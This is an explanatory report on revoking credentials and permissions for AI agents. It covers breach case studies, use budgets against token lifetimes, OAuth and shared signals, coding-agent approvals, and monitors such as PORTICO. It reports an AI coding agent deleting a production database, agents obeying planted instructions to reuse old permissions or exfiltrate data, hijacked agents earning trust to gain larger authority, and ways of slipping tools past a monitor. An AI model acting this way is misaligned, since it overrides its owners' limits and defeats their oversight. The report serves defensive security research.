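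In its account, Microsoft calls the key "inactive" but also lists it among the keys that were valid at the time. Presumably the company meant that it no longer signed tokens with the key. Cloudflare's term "unused" has the same weakness. Both words describe what the owner does with a credential, but a thief can use it as long as a service still accepts it.

Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is that operational errors let the key leave its secure environment, and that the group then stole it through an engineer's account during an intrusion between April and August 2021. If so, the key was already past its planned retirement when it was stolen, and retiring it on time would have made it useless to the group.

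The Board also recommends that providers record every token they issue and accept only tokens in that record, as Google does where possible. This safeguard works even if someone forgets to retire a key. With it, Microsoft's email service would have rejected the forged tokens despite their valid signatures. The Board notes that the method doesn't extend to outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

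### How long the old grants lasted

Strictly defined, an exposure window starts with a revocation, and only Cloudflare's case comes close to fitting that definition. For the other two, it is more useful to measure how long the credential worked after it should have stopped working, or after misuse began.

| Incident | When the grant should have ended | Known misuse began | When it was cut off | Time beyond its proper end |
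|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's Salesforce tokens | No date set; for former customers, when they left | 8 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Unknown; 12 days of known misuse |
| Cloudflare's Smartsheet account | In the rotation after 18 October 2023 | 15 November 2023 | 23 November 2023 | Up to 36 days |
| Microsoft's signing key | March 2021 | 15 May 2023 | 27 June to 3 July 2023 | About 27 months |

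Once the companies identified the credential involved, they acted within hours or days. Nearly all of the delay came earlier, while they either didn't know the credential still worked or didn't know anyone was misusing it. Faster delivery of revocations would have made little difference to any of the three breaches.

### How many old secrets still work

Incidents that companies disclose are a poor guide to how common the problem is. The largest measurement comes from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets and so benefits from alarming figures. It scans public code on GitHub for passwords, access keys and tokens, and tests whether they work. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that 64% of the valid secrets the company detected in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The shares for secrets detected in 2023, 2024 and 2025 were 66%, 70% and 77%.

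GitGuardian had tested the same 2022 secrets a year earlier and found nearly 70% still valid. Fewer than one in ten of those stopped working over the next twelve months, whereas 23% of the secrets found in 2025 had already stopped working by the latest test. The groups differ, but the pattern suggests that owners who don't revoke a secret soon after it leaks seldom revoke it later.

These percentages describe secrets that had already leaked publicly, so they may overstate how careless organisations are with their other secrets. They also cover only secrets that GitGuardian can test, which excludes 46% of those it considers critical. GitGuardian cautions that many working secrets give access to little of value. Still, a publicly leaked secret is about the clearest case for revocation, and most owners had not revoked theirs.

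Setting up agents can leave credentials in more places. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Anyone who pastes a key into such a file creates another copy that the next person to revoke the key will need to know about.

### Why owners hesitate

GitGuardian's explanation is that teams fear causing an outage. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (2026), an article in which GitGuardian promotes its products, describes how this happens. A security engineer finds a leaked key that still works but can't see which programs depend on it. The developers who know are busy with other work, and they would have to investigate because the alert gives only a file name and a type of secret. Other teams manage the accounts and key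 storage, and each knows part of the answer. The request ends up in a backlog.

Engineers also have an incentive to delay revoking keys. If revoking a key stops the payment system, everyone knows within minutes who did it, whereas leaving the key alone will probably cause no trouble, and any theft may come years later, when someone else is responsible. Microsoft's outage shows that the fear of breaking something can be well founded. Microsoft's mistake was to stop replacing keys without setting a date to start again. A decision to pause can also go stale, so it needs an expiry date or an alert as much as the key does.

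An inventory makes revoking credentials less risky. For each credential, it should at least record who issued it, who holds copies, what depends on it and who can approve its removal. Service logs can supply some of this, but a lack of recent use is weak evidence that nobody needs a credential. An agent that prepares accounts once a quarter may generate no log entries for almost three months. If the logs show no use, the owner can disable the credential in an easily reversible way and see whether anything fails.

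For a planned replacement, GitGuardian advises issuing a new credential, moving every program over to it, watching for failures, then revoking the old one and confirming that it no longer works. That final test would have exposed Cloudflare's omission if the company had run it on every credential in the breach, including those it thought unused. But this order is dangerous when a thief is already using the credential, because the theft continues while the owner looks for dependent programs. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked first and repaired the connections afterwards. An owner who has already recorded what revocation will break can decide in minutes whether to revoke first.

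## Limiting a permission by time or by number of uses

In the three breaches, most of the delay came before anyone revoked the credential. After a revocation, the damage depends largely on how fast the holder makes requests. A person who makes one request a second can make 60 in the minute before a token expires, while an agent may make thousands. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Vladyslav Parakhin of Okta calculates how much an agent can do with an outdated copy of a permission.

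### How many operations can follow a revocation

Parakhin measures time in ticks, which could be seconds or hundredths of a second. Suppose an agent performs *v* operations per tick, a message takes *d* ticks to cross the network, and the agent's owner revokes its permission.

If the issuer sends a notice immediately, the agent can perform at most *v* × *d* operations before the notice arrives. If the system instead asks the issuer every *c* ticks whether the permission still holds, the limit is *v* × (*d* + *c*), because a revocation just after a check goes unnoticed for a full interval and the answer to the next check takes time to arrive. With neither notices nor checks, the agent can continue until its token expires. If the issuer granted the token just before the revocation, the agent can perform *v* × *T* operations, where *T* is the token's time-to-live.

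A *use budget* limits how many operations a grant allows before the system must check it again. If the owner revokes the grant after the agent has used *k* of its *n* operations, the agent can still perform *n* − *k* more. It must then ask the issuer for a new budget, and the issuer refuses. So the agent can perform at most *n* operations after revocation, however fast it works.

| Design | Most operations after revocation | Example at 100 operations per tick |
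|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | *v* × *d* | 5-tick delay: 500 |
| Periodic checking | *v* × (*d* + *c*) | 5-tick delay, check every 23 ticks: 2,800 |
| Time-to-live | *v* × *T* | 60-tick lifetime: 6,000 |
| Use budget | *n* | Budget of 50: 50 |

These are worst cases. If a revocation comes at a random moment, on average half the token's lifetime or budget will already be used, which halves the last two figures. Even so, software can perform many operations within a short lifetime. At 100 operations a second, the five-minute tokens proposed in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* would allow up to 30,000 operations after a revocation.

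### What the simulations add

Parakhin simulated the four designs in three invented business settings and ran each combination ten times. The table shows the average number of operations after revocation.

| Scenario | Immediate notice | Periodic checking | Time-to-live | Use budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent copies sales records at 100 operations per tick | 500 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 50 |
| Ten payment agents in a delegation chain each act in about half of all ticks | 14.9 | 35.3 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
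| An agent suddenly speeds up to 12 operations per tick, and a monitor revokes its permission | 108.0 | 10.8 | 2,950.8 | 16.0 |

The sales agent works at a constant speed, so every run gives the same result and the simulator just multiplies the inputs. The figure for periodic checking is 2,400 rather than 2,800 because the calculation uses a network delay of one tick instead of the five specified in the scenario's settings.

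In the payments scenario, the budget did no better than the time-to-live. Revoked permissions stayed in use longest under the budget, for up to 37 ticks on average, compared with 20 under the time-to-live. The timing of the revocation helped the time-to-live, because it came at tick 100, when the 120-tick tokens had only 20 ticks left.

Parakhin highlights the anomaly scenario, where the time-to-live allowed 184 times as many operations as the budget (2,950.8 against 16.0). But the tokens in that scenario lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so no token ever expired. The 2,950.8 figure therefore counts the operations the agent performed in the roughly 246 ticks before the simulation stopped, and a longer run would have produced a larger ratio.

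Periodic checking also beat the budget in this scenario, and immediate notice did far worse than either. Parakhin explains that the issuer's notices hold up the process while it waits for agents to confirm them. The simulator may also have favoured checking. Its checks caught the revocation after 1.9 ticks on average, which would be impossible if they had faced the scenario's 10-tick network delay. The simulations mostly confirm arithmetic, and none measures a deployed system.

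### The price of a small budget

At 100 operations per tick, a budget of 50 operations lasts half a tick. A token that expired after half a tick would allow the same number. The budget's 120-fold advantage over the 60-tick token in the sales scenario therefore comes from renewing the permission 120 times as often.

The budget's one advantage is that nobody has to predict the agent's speed. If the agent speeds up, it uses up its budget and has to renew sooner. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, gives the example of an advertising agent. A single instruction to move money towards the best-performing adverts could lead it to make hundreds of changes within seconds. Someone who chose a token lifetime by watching the agent on a quiet day would have underestimated the risk.

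Parakhin puts the overhead of a 50-operation budget at 2%, because one operation in 50 requires a renewal. This understates the overhead for a fast agent. He assumes that a renewal takes one tick, in which the sales agent can perform 100 operations. If the agent stops for each renewal, it works for half a tick and then waits for a full tick, which cuts its speed by two thirds. It could request the next budget early, but it might then hold parts of two budgets when the owner revokes the permission.

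### Leases

Designers of file systems faced the same choice between frequent renewals and long-lived copies in the 1980s. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) studied workstations that kept copies of files from a central server. They defined a lease as giving its holder specified rights over something for a limited period. A workstation that read a file might receive a ten-second lease, during which it could reread its own copy without contacting the server. During that time, the server had to get the workstation's approval before letting anyone change the file. Leases also covered the workstation's copy of the record of who could open the file.

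When someone wanted to change a file, the server asked every leaseholder for approval. If a leaseholder had crashed or lost its connection, the server waited for its lease to run out. Longer leases therefore needed fewer renewals but caused longer delays after a failure.

If a workstation reads a file *R* times a second and its lease lasts *t* seconds, one request to the server covers 1 + *Rt* reads. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second, so a ten-second lease covered about 9.6 reads and cut requests to roughly a tenth of the number needed to check at every read. By the same formula, a 30-second lease would have cut them to about 4%. They recommended about ten seconds because longer leases reduced requests little further and kept all the disadvantages.

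Parakhin also calls his time-limited tokens leases, but they lack the server's promise. Under a true lease, the shop owner's withdrawal would take effect only when the agent agreed or its lease ran out. The agent could act for just as long as with a token, but it would have permission throughout. An access token is more like a DNS record, which Gray and Cheriton point out may change while other computers are still using their copies. A true lease is useful when a permission moves from one holder to another. If the shop waits for the first agent's lease to run out before letting a second agent issue refunds, the two can never both be authorised to pay the same customer.

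### Where a use budget fails, and what a time limit adds

A use budget can let a slow agent keep acting long after its permission is withdrawn. If the refund agent refunds five customers a day and has 50 uses left when the owner withdraws its permission, it can keep issuing refunds for ten days.

A single operation can also do all the harm. Parakhin cites an AI coding agent that deleted a company's production database. A budget of 50 operations would not have prevented this. He acknowledges that a budget limits the number of operations, not their effect, and that a compromised agent could choose the most damaging ones. The shop could count pounds instead of payments, so that one refund of £5,000 would use as much of the budget as a hundred of £50. A deletion has no amount in pounds to count, so it needs a fresh check in the same step as the action.

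The limit of *n* applies separately to each permission that each agent holds, so ten agents with 60 operations each can perform 600 in total. If every new copy of an agent received its own budget, an agent could increase its total budget by copying itself. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) proposes tracking one joint budget for a family of agents that copy and replace one another.

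In Parakhin's simulator, each agent tracks its own remaining operations, and a hijacked agent could ignore that count. It is safer for the service that receives the requests to keep the count. But if several services accept the same token, they need a shared counter, and checking it at every operation takes about as long as asking whether the permission still holds. Giving each service its own share of the allowed operations avoids this delay.

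A time limit fixes the problem of the slow agent, and a budget fixes the time limit's problem with fast ones. A grant that carries both ends at whichever limit comes first, so it allows at most the smaller of *n* and *v* × *T* operations:

| Agent | One-hour token only | Budget of 50 only | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent, five payments a day | One hour, usually one payment or none | Ten days, 50 payments | One hour, usually one payment or none |
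| Sales agent, 100 updates a second | One hour, 360,000 updates | Half a second, 50 updates | Half a second, 50 updates |

Parakhin concludes that agents performing more than about ten operations a second should not hold time-limited credentials, though this should apply only to credentials limited by time alone. Neither a time limit nor a use limit removes what the agent has already learned. As he notes, an agent that has read 50 customer records still has their contents after its permission ends.

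### How OAuth handles revocation and checking

OAuth's revocation standard, by Lodderstedt and colleagues, covers only revocation requested by the program that holds the token. The program tells the authorisation server that it no longer needs the token, for instance because the user has logged out or uninstalled the program. The server confirms that the token belongs to that program and cancels it. If the server replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the program must assume that the token still exists and may try again later.

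This suits abandoned tokens, such as the one Drift apparently still held for its former customer SpyCloud. It doesn't protect the shop's owner from an agent that never sends the request. She can withdraw her permission at the authorisation server in other ways, but the payment service still has to find out. When tokens are self-contained, the standard leaves that step to the companies involved and suggests short-lived tokens as an alternative.

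The payment service can check whether a token is active by sending it to the authorisation server, as *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes. The server has to check for both expiry and revocation before it answers. If the token is inactive, the server should not explain why, so as not to reveal too much to the service. The agent then can't tell from the refusal whether its token expired or the owner revoked it, and has to request a new token to find out.

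To reduce network traffic, the service may store the answer and reuse it, but not after the token expires. Richer warns that a revoked token can still work while the service relies on a stored answer. The service is in effect checking periodically, with the storage time as the interval. If the payment service stores answers for 30 seconds, an agent making 100 requests a second can make about 3,000 requests after its token is revoked, plus any made while the answer is in transit. For highly sensitive systems, Richer advises storing no answers and accepting the extra traffic.

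### Shared signals

Notices between companies took longer to standardise. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three final standards to close what it called a critical gap. A service that relied on another organisation to log users in could not receive security updates afterwards, although sessions often lasted days or weeks.

The underlying standard is the Shared Signals Framework. A draft of it, *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2024), defines the format of the notices and how a receiver manages its stream of them. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) specifies particular notices, which cover "human or robotic users". One reports that a session has been revoked. Another reports a change to something stated in a token, such as the holder's role, so a service can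 reduce an agent's access without ending it.

A notice can include both the time of the revocation and the time the sender issued the notice. In the standard's illustrative example, these are 168 seconds apart, long enough for an agent working at 100 operations a second to perform 16,800 operations. The revocation time is optional, so a reviewer may not be able to tell from the notice alone how long the sender took to issue it.

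The formula for immediate notice no longer holds if the notice gets lost. Gray and Cheriton describe how the Andrew file system of the 1980s handled this. Its server notified workstations of changes, and workstations also checked every ten minutes in case a notice had gone missing. A draft profile that the OpenID Foundation (2026) published in February lets a receiver request a test notice to confirm that its stream works. Without such a test, a receiver can't distinguish a broken stream from a period with no events. The profile also lets receivers collect notices at intervals instead of having them sent, which adds the same delay as periodic checking.

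The OpenID Foundation says Apple, IBM and Okta are among the adopters. Companies first tested their products against the final standards in October 2025 (OpenID Foundation, *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP*, 2025). The draft profile, which is meant to make different companies' systems work together, is taking longer. In September 2026 the working group decided to revise it and restart the review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

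### What the OpenID Foundation recommends for agents

In the white paper, South calls revocation for agents "largely unsolved". The hardest case is a token that an agent can narrow and pass to another agent without contacting the issuer, because the issuer may not know that the new holder exists. South expects shared signals to help but says nobody can yet guarantee that a revocation reaches every system in time. South therefore recommends limiting the number of operations a credential allows, to reduce the damage if a revocation arrives late, but doesn't suggest how large the limit should be or who should keep the count.

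Short expiry times can be a problem for long tasks. One of South's examples is an agent that spends days or weeks setting up accounts, equipment and benefits for a new employee. A short-lived token tied to one person's login session would expire long before the agent finished. The white paper suggests giving the agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who started the task, so that it can obtain new tokens throughout.

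That identity then becomes worth stealing. Revoking the agent's current tokens leaves its registration in place, along with any trust other systems have in it. South therefore recommends deleting the identity from the company's central directory when the agent is retired or compromised. South also recommends notifying every connected service so that each can remove the agent from its own access lists. A service that misses the notice may still list an agent that no longer exists.

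## Coding agents: ending a permission when the task or the agent changes

Time limits and use budgets end a permission at a point set in advance, whether or not the agent still needs it. A coding agent, which edits files and runs commands in a developer's software project, may need one file for ten minutes and another all week. To end each permission when the need for it ends, a system has to tie the permission to both the task and the agent that received it, since either can change.

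### What "always allow" saves

When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wants to run a project's tests with the command `npm test`, it shows the developer the command and offers several answers. "Yes" approves it once. "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" approves every command that begins with those words, because the asterisk stands for any text. Anthropic explains that Claude Code saves this rule in a settings file for the repository, the folder that holds the project's code and history, and applies it in all later sessions there. Two other widely used agents save similar rules:

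| Agent | What a saved approval covers | Where it is kept | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Commands that match a pattern, or one web domain | A settings file for the repository | The developer removes the rule |
| Copilot in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor | A command or the words it begins with, one web host, or one file or folder | On the machine where the agent runs | The developer changes it or resets all approvals |
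| OpenAI's Codex | Commands that begin with given words | A rules file in the user's home folder | The developer edits the file |

In Claude Code, permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends, and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a choice between approving something for the current session and always allowing it. But none of the three companies describes an expiry date for a saved rule. OpenAI's *Rules* lists five fields that a rule can contain, including one for why the rule exists but none for when that reason will lapse. If a developer saves an approval for a command to fix one bug, that approval may still apply a year later.

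A saved rule can also go stale without any change to its text. The command `npm test` runs the test script named in the project's `package.json` file. If a colleague changes that script so that it also uploads the results to an outside server, the old rule still matches. *Permission modes*, from the data platform company Snowflake, describes a stricter design. Each approval covers only the exact statement shown, so the agent must ask again if the procedure, argument or target changes. By default, Snowflake's agent also needs explicit approval to edit `package.json`. This prevents the agent from changing what an approved command does without the user's approval, but a colleague can still edit the file.

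Developers can withdraw a Claude Code permission rule while the agent is working, and the change applies from its next tool call. In earlier versions, it applied only after the agent had finished its turn. Asking the agent in conversation to stop using a command doesn't revoke the rule, because the surrounding program, not the model, enforces permissions.

### Lending a file for one subtask

In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes PORTICO, a monitor that sits between a coding agent's model and its tools. Before the work begins, someone writes a contract stating what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end each temporary grant, and what is always forbidden.

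In the worked example, the agent has to add an optional timeout setting to a program, which means passing the setting from one file, `api.py`, to another, `serialization.py`. At first the agent can use only the API file, that file's tests and the command that runs them. The contract makes the serialization file available on request and forbids a file of notes about packaging. The task then runs as follows:

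1. The agent tries to read the packaging notes, and PORTICO refuses.
2. The agent requests the serialization file. PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract and issues handles, which are references that each work for one file and one kind of action while this grant lasts.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles. PORTICO checks each handle before it lets the action run.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO revokes the grant and removes the handles from the options it shows the agent.
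5. The agent tries an old handle, and PORTICO refuses.

PORTICO treats a subtask as ended only after a trusted event, such as the result of tests that PORTICO itself launched, a change of phase in the workflow software, or a decision by an authenticated person. The agent's own statement that the subtask is complete has no effect on the grant. To regain access to the file, the agent needs a new trusted event as well as a new request. Otherwise a hijacked agent could regain access at any time by announcing another subtask.

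The design works only if every tool call passes through the monitor. When several calls run at once, PORTICO must recheck the handle immediately before the action takes effect, because the grant may end between the first check and the action. As with time and use limits, the agent keeps whatever it has already read after the grant ends.

### What the experiments found

Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of revocation by comparing PORTICO with a monitor that issued the same grants at the same times but never withdrew them. The agent, which used the openly available model Qwen3-Coder 30B, completed the task in all ten runs under each monitor. When it tried to reread the borrowed file afterwards, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other monitor allowed all ten.

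This result follows almost directly from the design, since a monitor that never revokes a permission has no basis for blocking its reuse. A more informative test covered six cases in which the model used a temporary permission properly and then received a planted instruction to use it again to change a file, alter the project's version-control data or contact an outside server. Without revocation, all six forbidden actions went through, so the model's own judgement gave no protection. PORTICO blocked all six. Santos-Grueiro cautions that these are targeted checks and don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

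PORTICO also hides expired handles from the agent, but it is unclear whether this reduces attempts at forbidden actions. In one set of tasks, the monitor blocked 84 attempts when the agent could see forbidden options and 67 when they were hidden. In another set, it blocked 39 when the options were visible and 48 when they were hidden. No forbidden action took effect in either case, because the monitor checked each action before it ran.

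A larger test placed tempting but forbidden resources in 17 scenarios and ran each one five times. An agent with full access broke the contract in every run. Agents broke it in 82% of runs when given a fixed list of allowed tools, and in 86% when confined to part of the computer by a sandbox. With PORTICO, there were no violations in 85 runs. However, the same contract set the monitor's rules and defined violations, so this result shows that PORTICO enforced its contract. A badly written contract could have produced the same score while allowing real harm.

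The stricter control came at a cost to the work:

| Test | With PORTICO | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 37 coding tasks, five runs each | 161 of 185 completed | 180 of 185 with a fixed list of allowed tools |
| 42 combinations of a real project's task and a model setup | 31 of 42 completed | 42 of 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task |

The first comparison combines the effects of starting with few permissions and of losing them later. Starting with few sharply reduces task completion if the agent can't ask for more. A version of PORTICO without requests completed 21% of the same coding tasks, against 87% for the full version. The second comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of revocation alone. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed a grant too early or gave no way to renew it, and to agents that didn't ask again.

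In the main test on real projects, all 14 tasks succeeded without violations under all six set-ups, including full access, so the test showed no difference between them. In a trial of three tasks with commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed all three under PORTICO, while Gemini 3.5 Flash completed one. Gemini did no better when the monitor never revoked anything, but it completed all three with full access. Its failures probably came from trouble requesting permissions rather than from losing them, though three tasks are too few to be sure.

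Somebody also has to write the contracts, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes. Templates may help, since eight templates reproduced the structure of 35 of the 36 contracts held back for testing. The method suits work with a recognisable end, such as a test that passes or a refund that the payment service confirms. It would be harder to apply to an agent that watches a market for months, because no event marks when the agent has finished with a source.

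### When the agent itself changes

Long-running agents collect memories, load new tools and move to newer models, often while a permission granted earlier remains in force. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, consider a coding agent that a developer has allowed to diagnose a failing test. The agent later saves text from an untrusted tool as a lasting rule for itself, or replaces a local test with one that uses the network. The permission still applies, even though the developer never assessed the changed agent.

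They propose that each grant should carry a *transition envelope*, a list of the kinds of change that the grant survives. If any other change occurs, a monitor outside the agent's control suspends the grant before the next action that needs it. The envelope can cover six kinds of change:

- the model, instructions, memory or code that steers the agent
- its tools and credentials
- the other agents to which it passes work
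- the phase of the task
- outside content that becomes a lasting influence on its behaviour
- the safeguards around it, such as approval rules and logs

A change of phase is the easiest change to overlook. When a coding agent finishes testing and begins to publish its work, its model, memory and tools may all be the same, but its mistakes now reach other people. A system that monitors only the list of tools would miss this. A system could instead end the agent's permissions after any change to its stored data. This would catch every recorded change, but an agent that keeps notes would lose its permissions every time it wrote one.

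The envelope lets the owner choose between these extremes for each grant. The shop's owner might let the refund agent save new notes about customers without asking her again, but require a fresh approval if the supplier switches the agent to another company's model. Until she approved the switch, the agent couldn't issue even a £5 refund, because her doubt would be about the agent, not the amount.

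### Why good performance can't raise the ceiling

The second part of the proposal limits what the agent can do while the grant lasts. The owner fixes an *effect ceiling*, the full set of effects that the grant could ever allow the agent to produce. The agent's active authority can vary within that ceiling. If *B* is the ceiling and *P* is the authority that the software proposes, the agent receives only the overlap, *P* ∩ *B*. The software can reduce active authority at any time, but needs evidence to expand it. Only a new grant from the owner can change *B*.

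Suppose the shop's owner starts the agent with a limit of £50 per refund and sets a ceiling of £200. After a hundred refunds without a complaint, the software might raise the limit to £100 and later to £200, but it would not go above £200, however long the agent's record of success.

Zhang and Zhang accept that experience can justify giving an agent more freedom within an outer limit. They object to schemes in which experience can also raise that limit, because these guarantee only that the agent will stay within the highest level its own conduct can reach. The agent helps to produce the evidence used to judge it, so a hijacked agent could pay a hundred small refunds correctly in order to qualify for large ones. Competence is also different from resistance to attack, and an agent that writes excellent code may still obey an instruction hidden in a web page.

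The owner should therefore choose a ceiling she could tolerate if the agent were hijacked, and not rely on the lower starting limit. Keeping a hostile agent below the ceiling would require evidence that the agent can't create, such as the owner's signature or the result of an outside evaluation. Zhang and Zhang also suggest withdrawing authority that goes unused for a while, because active authority otherwise tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there. This reduces ordinary accidents but not the worst case, since the agent can regain the authority in the same way.

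They prove that changes to the agent can't take its effects beyond the ceiling, provided the monitor controls every protected action. They argue that the action's real effects lie within the request the monitor sees, that the request lies within the agent's active authority, and that this authority lies within the ceiling. The first of these claims is the weakest. In their counterexample, the agent's software loads a network tool without telling the monitor, and an approved test then sends its output to an outside server. The monitor sees only a local test and allows it, much as a saved rule for `npm test` would. The proof also treats effects one at a time, so an agent might still read a secret under one permission and leak it in a message that another permission allows.

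The paper has no experiments. It proposes measuring how often old grants persist after a change, how often the changed agent then exceeds the effects originally allowed, how often harmless changes suspend a grant, and how often users have to approve again. The last two will probably decide whether the idea is practical, because an owner who gets constant requests will widen the envelope until it stops almost nothing.

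### Evidence that is valid but no longer applies

A test result that justifies an agent's authority can go out of date in two ways. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) requires evidence to be both valid and applicable to support an agent's current authority. Evidence is *valid* if it still stands, for instance because nobody has withdrawn it and it hasn't expired. It is *applicable* if present circumstances match the conditions under which it supports a conclusion.

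Suppose the shop tests its refund agent in March, treats the result as valid for a year and replaces the underlying model in June. The test report is still genuine and checking its expiry date would reveal no problem, but it describes an agent that no longer runs. Certificate authorities face a similar problem when they reuse a domain check that is within its permitted age after the domain has changed hands.

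Evidence can also stop applying even though the agent hasn't changed. In Shajari's example, a trading agent passes its tests under assumptions about how sharply prices will move, and a market crisis then makes those assumptions false. The system could cut the agent's trading limits, require a person to approve each order, or restrict the agent to making recommendations. It could restore the earlier authority once suitable evidence exists, again within a ceiling the owner has set.

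This depends on someone recording what each piece of evidence assumes. If the shop's test report omits the model's version, software cannot detect that a new model has made the report irrelevant. Shajari built a prototype for trading and tested it with a simulated broker, so the results cover only one field and include no real trades.

### Which events should trigger a new check

A *re-verification trigger* is an event or limit that obliges the system to check a fact or grant again before relying on it. Each kind misses something that another would catch:

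| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Grants that everyone has forgotten | Changes before the deadline, and how much a fast agent does in the meantime |
| Use count | An agent that acts far more often than expected | A slow agent, or one very harmful action |
| End of a subtask | Access that only one step needed | Changes during the subtask, and endings that no trusted event reports |
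| Change of agent | A new model, memory or tool acting on an old approval | Changes in the outside world, and model updates that a provider doesn't announce |
| Change of premise | An approval based on an old price, document or spending limit | Any premise that nobody recorded |
| Unusual behaviour | Some stolen credentials and hijacked agents | Misuse that resembles normal work, and the harm done before an alert |

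The clock is the only one of the six that works when nobody has noticed or recorded anything, so it is a good backstop for the rest. Unusual behaviour is the least dependable. At Cloudflare in 2023, the intruder had been reading internal pages for about eight days before an alert reached the security team. A change of premise is more precise, but it works only if the approval is linked to the fact behind it. Shajari cites a case from the security organisation OWASP in which a purchasing agent obtains approval, its user's spending limit then falls, and the purchase goes ahead under the old approval. A system that had stored the spending limit with the approval could have detected the conflict.

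### The cost of asking people again

If every trigger produced a question for a person, the checks could defeat themselves, because people might start approving requests without reading them.

Product decisions show that repeated approval requests burden developers. GitLab, which runs a platform for software teams, originally cleared all approvals when a session with its agent ended. GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* proposes saving them to a file so that developers don't have to approve the same commands again in every session. OpenAI also limits approval requests for its own engineers. According to its *Running Codex safely*, common harmless commands run without approval, while dangerous ones are reviewed or blocked.

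This evidence is indirect. It shows that companies consider frequent requests enough of a problem to remove them, but neither document measures how often people approve something without reading it. The objection is plausible, but how much it matters is uncertain. GitLab's remedy also has a drawback, because it creates the long-lived saved approvals that other triggers are supposed to end.

Claude Code, Copilot and Codex all offer a mode in which a model assesses actions in the developer's place, which spares the developer some permission requests. Microsoft warns that its version can make mistakes. Such a reviewer may judge well whether a command looks dangerous, but it has little basis for judging whether the developer still wants the work done. Too many requests are a problem for these reviewers too, and when too many mundane actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises teams to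 "fix the boundary first", for example by giving the agent a narrow extra folder to write in.

However, a system can respond to a trigger without asking a person. PORTICO granted and revoked access to the serialization file automatically, because the contract already specified when the agent could have it. A system can handle the end of a subtask or an exhausted use budget in the same way, and ask a person only when the agent changes in a way the grant doesn't allow for or needs more access than the grant's ceiling permits. The person then gets fewer requests, all for decisions that only they can make.

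Coding agents could also offer an approval that lasts until the current task ends, so the agent would ask once per task and no rule would remain afterward. Copilot's session approvals come closest among the three products. But one session can cover several unrelated tasks, and if an agent runs for weeks, a session approval may still be in force after the developer has forgotten giving it.

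## Approvals withdrawn just before the agent acts

An owner can withdraw an approval while the agent is still preparing the approved action. The agent reads the approval, spends a few seconds composing a request and sends it. The service may then make the change and report success, even though the approval was withdrawn in the meantime. The *commit point* is the last moment when a system can still prevent an action's lasting effect, such as just before a payment service records a refund. If the system checks the approval any earlier, the owner can still withdraw it between the check and the commit point.

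### The gap between checking and acting

Programmers call this problem time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its classic form, which involves files on a shared computer. A program with special privileges checks that a user may open the file at a certain path. Before the program opens it, the user replaces the file with a link to a protected one, so the program opens the protected file. One remedy is to keep a reference to the file itself instead of relying on its path. Another is to check and open the file in a single *atomic* operation, which nothing can interrupt.

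In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards any design that saves time by remembering the result of an authority check. If authority changes, they wrote, the system must update every remembered result (quoted by the security blog Shostack + Friends, 2005).

Language models take seconds to choose an action, which widens the gap between checking a page and acting on it. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, an agent picks a spot to click on the Forbes homepage, an advertisement loads over it, and the click lands on the advertisement. A price can also rise between an agent's decision to buy and its click. The researchers found such failures across ten open-source browser agents. Their remedy checks the page for changes immediately before each action, which cuts the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. It can't close the gap because an agent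 can't freeze a live web page.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In 56 of them, an agent could read something at one step and rely on it at a later step after it had changed. In one test, fusing pairs of tool calls into single calls cut the average gap between the two steps from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. With all the paper's defences combined, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell only from 12% to 8%.

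The July 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only two papers on this kind of flaw, both about changes to outside information such as files, messages and web pages. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the same idea to changes in the permission itself.

### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro's rule is called *commit-time authorisation*. A service may make a change only if at least one complete and current justification covers that exact change at the commit point. A justification can have five parts:

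- a live grant, such as an approval that nobody has withdrawn
- current premises, such as the version of the document that the approver saw
- finished dependencies, such as a review that had to come first
- an exact match between what the grant covers and what the service is about to do
- an eligible path, meaning that the run or branch of work making the request may still act

The service's policy states which parts a given change needs. The grant and the exact match are always compulsory.

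The same approval must be both live and given for the current version. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a ticket, now at version 8, that an agent wants to change. Approval 3 is still live but was given at version 7. Approval 4 was given at version 8, but the approver has since revoked it. In the online shop, the ticket could be a customer's refund request, and version 8 could add a message saying that a replacement has arrived. The first approver never saw that message, while the second saw it, agreed to the refund anyway and then changed her mind.

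Suppose a program checks each requirement separately:

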